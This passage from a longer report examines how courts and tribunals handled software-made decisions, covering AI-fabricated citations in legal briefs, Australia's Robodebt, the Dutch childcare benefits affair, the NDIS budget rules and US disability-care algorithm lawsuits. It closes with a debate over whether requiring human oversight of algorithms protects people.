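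Courts have also begun to reward honesty. The judges in *Lnu* wrote that lighter sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. Some lawyers still try to hide the problem or repeat it. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, opponents pointed out false quotations in a brief. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). He led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not penalise the firm. Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers for an American campaign group had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

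Some courts are starting to require citation checks before filing. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that anyone filing a document must state in it that they have verified that the authorities it cites exist and are cited accurately. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule about AI and decided against it. Lawyers in federal court already vouch for a document's legal basis by signing it, so another certificate adds little to their duty, though it might remind them to check. Requiring a link to each cited case would do more, because a lawyer can sign a certificate without opening a database.

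More accurate tools could lead lawyers to check less. If one citation in five is false, a lawyer soon learns to check them all, but if only one in 500 is false, she may go months without finding an error and stop looking. The remaining errors may also be harder to find, like those in *Leiske*, where the cases were real but the brief misstated their contents.

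## How did tribunals and courts treat benefit debts calculated by software?

Benefit debts are among the easier software outputs to check. Members of an Australian tribunal checked debts from the scheme known as Robodebt, found that the method was wrong, and cancelled the debts of people who appealed, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterward. For most of a decade, Dutch courts upheld ruinous demands to repay childcare benefits, mainly because judges thought the statute left them no choice.

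### How Robodebt created false debts

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, calculates most working-age payments by the fortnight, so wages earned in March generally don't reduce a benefit paid in August. The tax office records income by the year. From 2015, software at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, divided a person's annual income evenly between fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings for each one.

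Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Earnings after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

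The totals agree, but she now appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she claimed. If her benefit was A$550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she seems to have been entitled to only A$125. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is A$5,525, or nearly A$6,080 with a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone whose pay never varies. A woman who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it from Centrelink would have the same annual income on her tax record as the woman in the table. A mismatch between the two sets of records was therefore a sensible reason to ask questions, as a facial recognition match can be, but it couldn't show which of the two women Centrelink was dealing with.

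Centrelink left recipients to settle that question. Some had to verify income from as far back as 2010, according to Mondaq's *Robodebt a government automated debt recovery system is unlawful Federal Court rules*, and many simply paid. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes others who couldn't answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. If a recipient didn't supply better evidence, the averaged figure stood. The law required the department to establish the debt, but in practice the recipient had to disprove it. The Post Office put its subpostmasters in roughly the same position.

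### Why the tribunal's decisions changed so little

A recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could re-examine the evidence and replace the department's decision with their own. Shorten writes in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that in 2016 the tribunal began to question the legal basis for averaging. The best-known decisions came in 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, who held that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

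These decisions helped only the people who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish its first-level social security decisions, so lawyers for other recipients could not easily learn of them. An appeal to the second level would have made the dispute public, but the department didn't appeal Carney's decisions or similar ones that followed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*).

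The department had a strong financial reason to accept these defeats rather than appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Few people would hire a lawyer over that sum. If 1,000 of them had won at the tribunal, the department would have lost about A$2 million, less than 0.3% of the total, whereas a public defeat on appeal might have cost it the rest as well.

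Some officials didn't know what the tribunal had decided. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read a key decision because a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, which seems manageable, and the branch only needed a way to pick out the important ones. The manager also hadn't read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

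That advice came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. The department again raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. That February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute that mentioned the possible need for legislation. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also advised that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, but the department left that advice in draft.

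The failure inside government was mostly that officials deferred to a policy that was supposed to save money. Automation bias explains little of what happened, because the lawyers who objected understood the method and the software did what its designers wanted. The tribunal members didn't defer to the software at all, but the department could limit the effect of their decisions by complying with each one and otherwise carrying on as before.

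### How a claim over one tax refund ended the scheme

Centrelink's letters to Deanna Amato had gone to an old address, so she learned that it was claiming A$2,754 from her only when it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709, according to InnovationAus. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case to the Federal Court. Centrelink cancelled the debt in September 2019, as the hearing approached. It had already cancelled the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had brought an earlier test case. Cancelling a debt gives the individual most of what she wants and can leave the court with nothing to decide, but Amato's lawyers continued her case.

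On 27 November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, and the court made orders that both sides had agreed to, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). The orders recorded that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed. Without a valid debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful. The government agreed to pay her A$92 in interest and her legal costs.

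Because the government conceded, the court never held a full hearing on a method that had been in use for about four years. The concession still stopped the scheme, because the government could no longer use averaging alone against anyone else. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million. A class action settled for another A$112 million in compensation, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. After evidence emerged that officials had known of the legal problem, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

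The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Several of the recommendations listed in the Commission's *Report* (2023) address how the department had limited the effect of its defeats. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions involving important points of law, that officials have a system for bringing such decisions to senior staff, and that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't.

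Holmes also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Those measures would have exposed averaging quickly, since anyone who has worked irregular shifts can see what is wrong with it. Publishing the tribunal's decisions might have helped even more, because the expert work was complete by 2017 but the people who needed it couldn't see it. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

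### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive a benefit in advance that covers part of their childcare costs, or most of them if their income is low. After the end of the year, the tax authority sets the final amount and reclaims any excess. From 2013 it used a model to help decide which applications to examine. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without any explanation of the scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

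The model selected people for checks, but a legal rule determined how much they had to repay. On the tax authority's reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs did not qualify for the benefit and had to repay all of it. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and the parents could prove they had paid only €600 of the remaining €1,000. They had to repay the full €9,000. If the benefit had instead covered 90% of the €9,600 in costs they could prove, they would have owed €360.

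Parents appealed, but the courts generally upheld this all-or-nothing approach. The highest court for such cases is a division of the Council of State, a body that also advises the government on legislation. For years it held that the statute required the authority to reclaim the whole sum, so neither officials nor judges could reduce a demand because it was disproportionate. Lower courts mostly followed this reading. On 23 October 2019 the division reversed its position, ruling that parents could keep a benefit in proportion to the costs they had shown and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family before reclaiming money.

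The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary inquiry described it in December 2020 as an unprecedented injustice and criticised the administrative courts along with ministers, officials and parliament itself. The government resigned the following month. In October 2021 a working group of district court judges reported that the district courts had followed the strict line for too long and given parents too little protection. The Council of State's division reached a similar conclusion about itself in November, and its chairman apologised.

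The courts upheld these demands by applying a legal rule, not by deferring to an algorithm. In a parent's appeal, the authority's evidence was a missing receipt or an unpaid contribution, not the score, and the judge may never have known that a model had selected the file. Many of the families also came to the authority's attention through fraud investigations of whole childcare agencies. The court would have applied the same rule and upheld the same demands if a clerk had chosen the same files by drawing lots.

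In some cases, judges deferred to the tax authority by accepting its account of the facts. A parent might say she had posted her receipts when the official file didn't contain them, and the authority sometimes left relevant documents out of the files it gave to courts. Better disclosure would have helped these parents, but not a mother who really had paid €400 too little, because under the strict reading of the law she lost even if everyone agreed on the facts.

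The change of course in 2019 is good evidence that this reading of the statute caused most of the harm in court. The division reached a different result although parliament had not changed the law, so the earlier judges had more choice than they believed. They may have kept to the strict reading because each ruling made it harder to abandon, or because politicians had been demanding toughness on benefit fraud.

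The model's unfairness was almost impossible to see from a single appeal. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 10% of the families in each group have a gap in their paperwork. If the authority checks 2% of one group and 10% of the other, about 20 families in the first group and 100 in the second will have to repay everything. A judge who hears one of those cases will find a genuine gap. She would need figures for all the families, including those the authority never checked, to discover that one group was five times as likely to face a demand.

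### Who can change a calculated disability budget?

Australians are now debating how much power a tribunal should have over a calculation that is not yet in use. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, wheelchairs and therapy, and more than 750,000 people have plans under it. At present, an official decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each person. If that person disagrees, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Appeals Tribunal in 2024, can review the individual supports and substitute its own decision.

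Under the new system, an assessor will interview the person about her daily life, using a standard questionnaire that records how often she needs help and how much. Legal rules called the budget method will then convert the assessment into a funding amount. *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), an August consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, divides supports into 18 categories with different funding calculations. A manual wheelchair might be funded at a set market price, while funding for help at home would depend on the estimated hours and the hourly cost. An official will approve the final plan.

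In late 2025, Guardian Australia reported on a briefing in which managers told staff that the tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding, and could only send the plan back for another assessment. According to CathNews, senators then pressed the agency that runs the scheme, and its deputy chief executive, Matthew Swainson, eventually confirmed that people would not be able to appeal to the tribunal against their total funding.

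The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing states in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) that the tribunal's legal role will not change and that it will still stand "in the shoes of the original decision maker". The tribunal would ask whether the assessment captured the person's needs accurately and whether the official applied the budget rules correctly, and it could arrange a new assessment.

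Both accounts could be largely true. Suppose the rules give a man ten hours of help a week, but his occupational therapist thinks he needs sixteen. If the assessor overlooked the help he needs at night, the tribunal can order a new assessment, and his budget should rise. If the assessor recorded everything accurately and the official applied the rules correctly, he could still appeal, but the tribunal would apparently have to leave him with ten hours even if it agreed with the therapist.

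Ministers have rejected comparisons between the new method and Robodebt. Their prepared answers, released in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026), call these comparisons wrong and unhelpful, and emphasise that trained people will carry out the assessments and a human official will approve every plan. The answers also disclose that the new method will not use machine learning, whereas the existing system used it to build the "typical support packages" from which planners start. The tribunal has more power to depart from the result under the existing system, which has the more sophisticated technology.

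The comparison with Robodebt does fail in one respect, though it offers participants little comfort. Carney could reject income averaging because the statute didn't authorise it. The budget method will be part of the law, and a tribunal has to apply the law even when it produces a poor result. That puts its members closer to the position Dutch judges thought they were in before October 2019. A court might still strike down a rule that went beyond what the Act allows, but that would take a lawsuit, which is a much bigger undertaking than an appeal to the tribunal. (In the United States, people have brought such lawsuits against care formulas.)

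There is a reasonable case for a standard method. The department argues that current decisions are inconsistent and that people's funding shouldn't depend on whether they can afford expert reports. Appeals have more than doubled since 2023–24, according to National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026). The Law Council of Australia's *NDIS rules* (2026) supports the aim of fairer and more consistent budgets but doubts that the new process will achieve it. A formula treats people with the same answers alike, so if it undervalues night-time care, it will do so for everyone who needs it. Such an error should be easier to find and correct than errors spread across thousands of inconsistent decisions, provided outsiders can see the formula and someone has the power to change it.

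So far the government has not published how it will turn NDIS assessment scores into money. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026) summarises the 1,518 responses to the first consultation. Many people asked whether algorithms would replace human decisions, and respondents also wanted the government to publish the calculations and provide a review independent of the agency. The government postponed the start from mid-2026 to April 2027. In the August consultation paper, it promised details of the calculations later in the year, after the agency had tested them in mock assessments. It also asked the public when a person should get a replacement assessment, which matters a great deal because a new assessment may be the only way to get a larger budget.

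A separate bill allowed for automated decisions within the scheme, subject to protections, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Parliament had passed it by late August, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The bill also provided for independent reviewers to examine its effect on appeal rights. Their review is due to begin in October 2027, six months after the first participants start moving to calculated budgets.

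## How have people overturned benefit cuts made by software?

Several American states already use formulas to decide how much disability care people receive, as Australia plans to, and some of the people who lost care have sued. They have won more often by challenging how the state introduced or explained its formula than by arguing that the results were wrong. A court can decide a challenge to the state's procedure without understanding the software, but the state can often respond by bringing back a similar formula and introducing or explaining it better.

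Most of these lawsuits rely on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes away liberty or property. American courts count a benefit that someone already receives as property. To decide how careful the state's procedure must be, they follow *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and what that procedure would cost the government.

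### Arkansas: home care hours

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. According to Midpage (2017), a digest of court rulings, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement for about 17 years to decide how many hours of care each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their questionnaire answers and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours.

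Arkansas had a reasonable motive for the change, since two nurses might give the same person different hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. Arkansas's algorithm cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35, and 47% of the people in the programme also lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm, took her case to a federal trial in 2016. Its *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that during the trial Brant Fries, the University of Michigan researcher who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had applied it incorrectly and put her in a less severe group than it should have.

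The judge, D. Price Marshall, ruled instead that the department hadn't adequately told Jacobs why her hours had changed. It had to restore them until it explained the specific reasons in writing. The ruling covered only Jacobs, but the department promised to fix its notices for everyone.

According to The Markup (2020), the lawsuits also revealed that the tool's supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that reduced the hours of hundreds of people. A better letter might not have exposed this error, because someone with cerebral palsy could have read which group she was in and checked every answer on her questionnaire without learning that the program mishandled her condition.

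Bradley Ledgerwood, whose case went furthest, has cerebral palsy and relies on his parents to help him eat, dress and move. A nurse had given him 56 hours of care a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). In January 2017 he and six others sued in state court. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and described going without food and lying in soiled clothes.

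Their legal argument was mostly about public notice, not the algorithm's accuracy. Arkansas agencies must notify the public before they adopt a rule, and the department's notice had not mentioned the new way of setting hours. A judge temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order that November. It also held that the plaintiffs didn't have to go through the department's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. This mattered because an appeal inside the department would have concerned one person's hours, not the rule that set everyone's. In May 2018 the judge barred the algorithm statewide until the department adopted it properly.

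The department first tried an emergency rule, which the judge blocked. He also held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because his earlier order had not expressly forbidden such a rule, according to Justia. Meanwhile, the department adopted another rule through the full procedure, which took effect on 1 October 2018, less than five months after the statewide ban, and the judge lifted the ban. The Supreme Court then dismissed the department's remaining appeal because there was nothing left to decide (Womack, 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

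The rulemaking victory was brief. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer in both cases, gives pressure outside court much of the credit for ending the algorithm. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, he recalls that press coverage forced the state to correct errors and that legislators eventually told the state to drop the algorithm.

The replacement took effect in January 2019. It also ran a questionnaire through an algorithm, this time to decide who qualified at all, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Gillespie et al* (2021). De Liban says the new tool found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible. Some of them may have been correctly judged ineligible, but many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid had told the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that it was failing to keep benefits in place during appeals, according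 to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023).

Three people sued again, naming individual officials because states are usually immune from paying damages in such cases. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals.

### Idaho: a budget formula built on bad data

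Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set a yearly budget for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded a person's needs, and the software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the figure to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other answers.

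When Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, it called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, helped recipients sue in January 2012. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill restored the old budgets and ordered the state to make the documents behind its calculations available. An appeals court upheld his order in 2015. Winmill also rejected the state's first two attempts at a new notice because neither explained why a person's budget had fallen.

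Once the plaintiffs' lawyers could see how the state had built the formula, they found serious problems with its data. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state began with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. It lost many more to identity numbers that matched nobody and to missing payments. One record showed a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original set. (The opinion puts the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300.)

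The state replied that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant, but a large sample can be unrepresentative. The state's own analyst found that one region had far fewer records than its population warranted. If care cost more there, the formula would set that region's budgets too low, and adding records from other regions wouldn't correct the error.

State officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% or 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 of the about 3,600 people in the programme. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than her budget, but Winmill noted that this doesn't help people whose budgets are too small. He also cited a human review process, which the state had since abolished, that raised 62% of the budgets it examined. He should have treated that figure more cautiously. It doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong overall,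 because people who think their budget is too low are the most likely to ask for a review.

In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in violation of due process. He went further than either Arkansas ruling by judging the tool itself. Because the two sides' experts disagreed, he didn't decide how to repair it. He told the state to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and test the tool regularly. The state's programme manager said she had always intended to test it, but that lawyers had advised the state to stop during the lawsuit.

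Winmill found the appeals process nearly as bad. Hearing officers couldn't change a budget, and participants could get more money only by showing that their "health and safety" required it, which nobody had defined. The state also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because its publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales, so participants couldn't prove that the assessor had added up their scores wrongly. Winmill answered that a protective order could cover the booklet and that participants needed only the relevant pages. New Jersey's appeals court later gave a similar answer in *Pickett*.

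Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and many could not have read the notice, let alone prepared an appeal. The judge therefore ordered the state to find someone competent to help each participant before it confirmed a cut.

In a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the state promised to build a new tool. The state says it was on course to introduce one in June 2022 until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring, according to a document published by the Idaho Legislature (2026). Another dispute was over an assessment the state was considering, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout an appeal "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports.

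In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders, to speed things up. According to the ACLU's account, last updated in November 2025, Idaho still hasn't introduced a fair replacement, nearly 14 years after the lawsuit began. The early order restoring recipients' budgets probably helped them more than the ruling on the formula.

### Michigan: automatic findings of fraud

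From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply in time, it could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency could demand the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a person supposedly overpaid $1,000 might owe $5,000 before interest.

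Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of it. The claimant may have moved, or found a job and stopped checking her account on the agency's website. As with Robodebt, the system counted a failure to reply as proof against her.

According to Michigan Public (2022), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. That may be a little high, because MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) gives a similar figure as the agency's first estimate of everyone affected by the automatic findings, some of whom may have committed fraud. But when the agency later reviewed such findings, it reversed most of them.

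In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in 2015, claimants argued that the agency had taken their property without due process when it took money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency eventually repaid them but resisted paying anything for the harm it had caused, which could include lost homes and bankruptcies.

In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court let the case continue only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). This excluded anyone who had lost money in the system's first year. In July 2022 the court held that the remaining claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights.

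The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people joined the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan. That is an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees, and their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost. But they were only about 8% of the 40,000. Most of the rest had missed a deadline that started when the state took their money, possibly before they understood that the accusation against them came from a computer.

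Because the case settled, no court held a trial on how MiDAS worked. But the 2022 ruling established that other people in Michigan can claim damages from the state when it takes their property without a fair procedure, whether or not it uses software.

### Houston: scores that nobody could check

The clearest explanation of why secrecy can violate due process comes from a case about teachers' jobs. Between 2011 and 2016, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with a secret algorithm. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News.

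Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. The district had given teachers summary reports and lists of the pupils linked to them, but not the algorithm or the full data, according to Midpage. The district couldn't see how SAS calculated the scores either. It also couldn't easily correct a mistake, because each score depended on other teachers' results. Fixing one meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score.

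In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the teachers go to trial on their claim that they had no fair way to challenge a score. He rejected their claim that using the scores at all was irrational, since the constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. Smith thought SAS's wish for secrecy was understandable but conflicted with the teachers' right to due process. He suggested that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using its scores to dismiss people.

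This solution is simpler than a protective order because Houston's teachers only needed the district to use other evidence, not an expert to read the code, as a defendant like Corey Pickett does. This solution works best when the government has an alternative, such as watching a teacher's lessons or asking a nurse. The Houston district settled in October 2017. It agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 towards the lawsuit's costs, according to a press release from the teachers' union AFT.

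### Why procedure wins more often than accuracy

It is easier to challenge a benefit cut because the notice didn't explain it than because the formula was inaccurate. A judge can tell whether a notice explains a cut by reading it, and a state has no good defence of a notice that gives no reasons. To decide whether a formula gives the right number of care hours, a judge must first settle what the right number is, and experts may disagree about that even if the software works perfectly. The constitutional test also makes the accuracy argument harder, as Houston's teachers discovered, because a state can defend an imperfect formula as reasonable.

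Procedural claims can still expose errors, because they give lawyers access to documents and witnesses. The faults in Arkansas's software emerged in cases about notice and rulemaking. Idaho's plaintiffs also had to fight for disclosure before they could challenge the data. Winmill might never have ruled on the tool's reliability if he had accepted the trade secret claim at the start.

Suing as a group makes this work affordable. By March 2016 Winmill had awarded the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees. A participant who lost $5,000 a year could hardly have spent that much on her own case, but divided among 3,600 participants, the fees come to about $111 each. The participants didn't have to pay even that, because a federal civil rights law lets judges order the losing government to pay the winners' lawyers. The state objected to paying for the investigation of the budget tool, but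 Winmill replied that the plaintiffs had needed to understand the tool to win.

The Supreme Court has since made this kind of funding less certain. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), it held that plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction can't recover fees if the government then changes its policy and ends the case. A state could now fight for years, drop its formula just before the final ruling and leave the lawyers unpaid. The recipients would be rid of the formula, but other legal aid offices might hesitate to take such cases.

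A victory also applies only to the system in dispute. Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need* that each state designs its own rules for home care. A ruling about Idaho's budgets therefore doesn't remove a similar fault from another state's formula. These four cases are famous because the plaintiffs gained something, so they can't show how often such challenges succeed.

### Newer cases, and a defeat

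A Nebraska case suggests that little has changed. The state assesses people with developmental disabilities using interRAI, a family of questionnaires that Arkansas's system was also based on. In September 2025 it sent Nicholas Bessey's guardian a notice that his funding level was "Intermediate" and "has not changed". The notice gave no dollar figure, but Bessey's yearly budget was falling from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19, a cut of 35%, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026).

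At a hearing in January 2026, his side pointed out wrong answers in the assessment, including some about his health conditions, medications and the help he needs with meals. The department's order upheld the cut because he "did not demonstrate" that correcting the answers would change his funding. But he had no way to demonstrate this, because the regulations don't say how the answers determine funding. The department could presumably have checked by entering the right answers and running the tool again.

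As in Arkansas, his lawyers claimed that the notice was inadequate, the criteria were secret and the state had failed to adopt the scoring method as a public rule. Under Nebraska law, filing the petition suspended the cut while the court considers the case. They also asked the court to bar the state from using the assessment to set anyone's funding until the state adopts proper rules, but to let people whose funding went up keep the increase. The old system had also underfunded some people, at least by the new tool's measure.

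In August, Nebraska hired a consulting firm to review the disability assessment tool (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). In October, frustrated disability advocates called on the governor to replace two senior officials (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*).

Another Nebraskan, Gillian Filyaw, had already lost a federal case in which she argued that the letter ending her Medicaid coverage violated due process. A federal appeals court dismissed her claim in August 2025 because she had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Federal courts can order state officials to stop breaking the law, but a state's immunity generally protects it from claims about past wrongs. Her case did not involve an algorithm,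 but a state could use the same defence against someone who lost coverage because of one. The ruling makes it risky to sue only after a benefit has ended, although other federal appeals courts have viewed such claims differently.

Courts sometimes rule on whether a system worked. In August 2024 a federal court found that Tennessee's Medicaid programme had broken the law by mistakenly cancelling coverage for thousands of people, partly because of faulty automation, according to WPLN's *A court ruling against TennCare drops while Medicaid politics shift*. The mistake was easier to identify than one in a dispute over care hours, because the law sets out who is eligible. Even so, the ruling came five years after the families sued.

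More disputes of this sort seem likely. In 2027 Medicaid and the federal food aid programme will check people's eligibility more often and impose stricter work requirements, and states are using AI for some of the extra work, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). People can lose benefits because the incomes they report on two forms differ slightly. De Liban told Axios that Arkansas had not projected how large its cuts would be.

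People whose private insurer refuses care cannot rely on due process, which binds governments rather than companies. Many older Americans get their public Medicare coverage through private insurers, some of which use algorithms to predict how long a patient will need nursing care. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families alleged that UnitedHealth had relied on such predictions to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. The families could not repeat the arguments from Arkansas or Idaho, so they argued that the insurer had breached its contract and its duty to deal with them in good faith.

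Insurers also have a financial incentive to use a tool that refuses too much care if they know few patients will appeal. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* describes this possibility as bad faith rather than a statistical problem. Medicare responded by telling insurers that they could not leave these decisions to their own algorithms and had to involve a human, according to an interview in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care*.

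## Does requiring a human decision-maker prevent blind reliance?

Medicare requires a human to be involved when insurers use algorithms, and this is the usual safeguard elsewhere too. Australian ministers, for example, promise that an official will approve every calculated disability budget. The rule is easy to adopt and hard to object to, but it only works if the person can tell when the tool is wrong and is willing to act on that judgment.

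### Green's case against the rule

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from a faulty algorithm.

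An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by paying somebody to click "approve". Twelve of the laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but many people won't know they can ask, and by then the decision may already have harmed them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The documents that call for meaningful involvement generally specify a person who can override the tool, understands it and considers all the relevant information, but they set no standard for how much of this is enough.

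Some of Green's evidence concerns people who follow bad advice, and some concerns people who reject good advice, as many American bail judges seem to. These findings are compatible, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes.

Green also thinks the rule can make matters worse by giving a flawed tool legitimacy. The highest courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores at sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. If a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who accepted its output, even if she could not realistically have spotted the error.

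Green would instead require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. That might well have stopped Robodebt. But nobody demands similar evidence for the unaided human judgement that a tool would replace, so the requirement could also block tools that would improve on that judgement.

### What people know that a tool doesn't

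The best reply to Green is that people often have information the tool lacks. *Judging the algorithm* (2022), a study of a tool that assesses the risk of partner violence in Spain's Basque Country, describes a stalking case in which the tool did not account for the key facts. A judge who has read the woman's statement can consider them. Green himself cites a counterexample, a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

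Extra information helps only if it is relevant, and some of the bail judges who did worse than their tool had relied on facts that predicted little. An official who overrides a score should therefore be able to name something the tool left out, such as a threat the defendant made that morning, and explain why it changes the risk. A feeling that the defendant was sincere would not be enough.

### When is a score already the decision?

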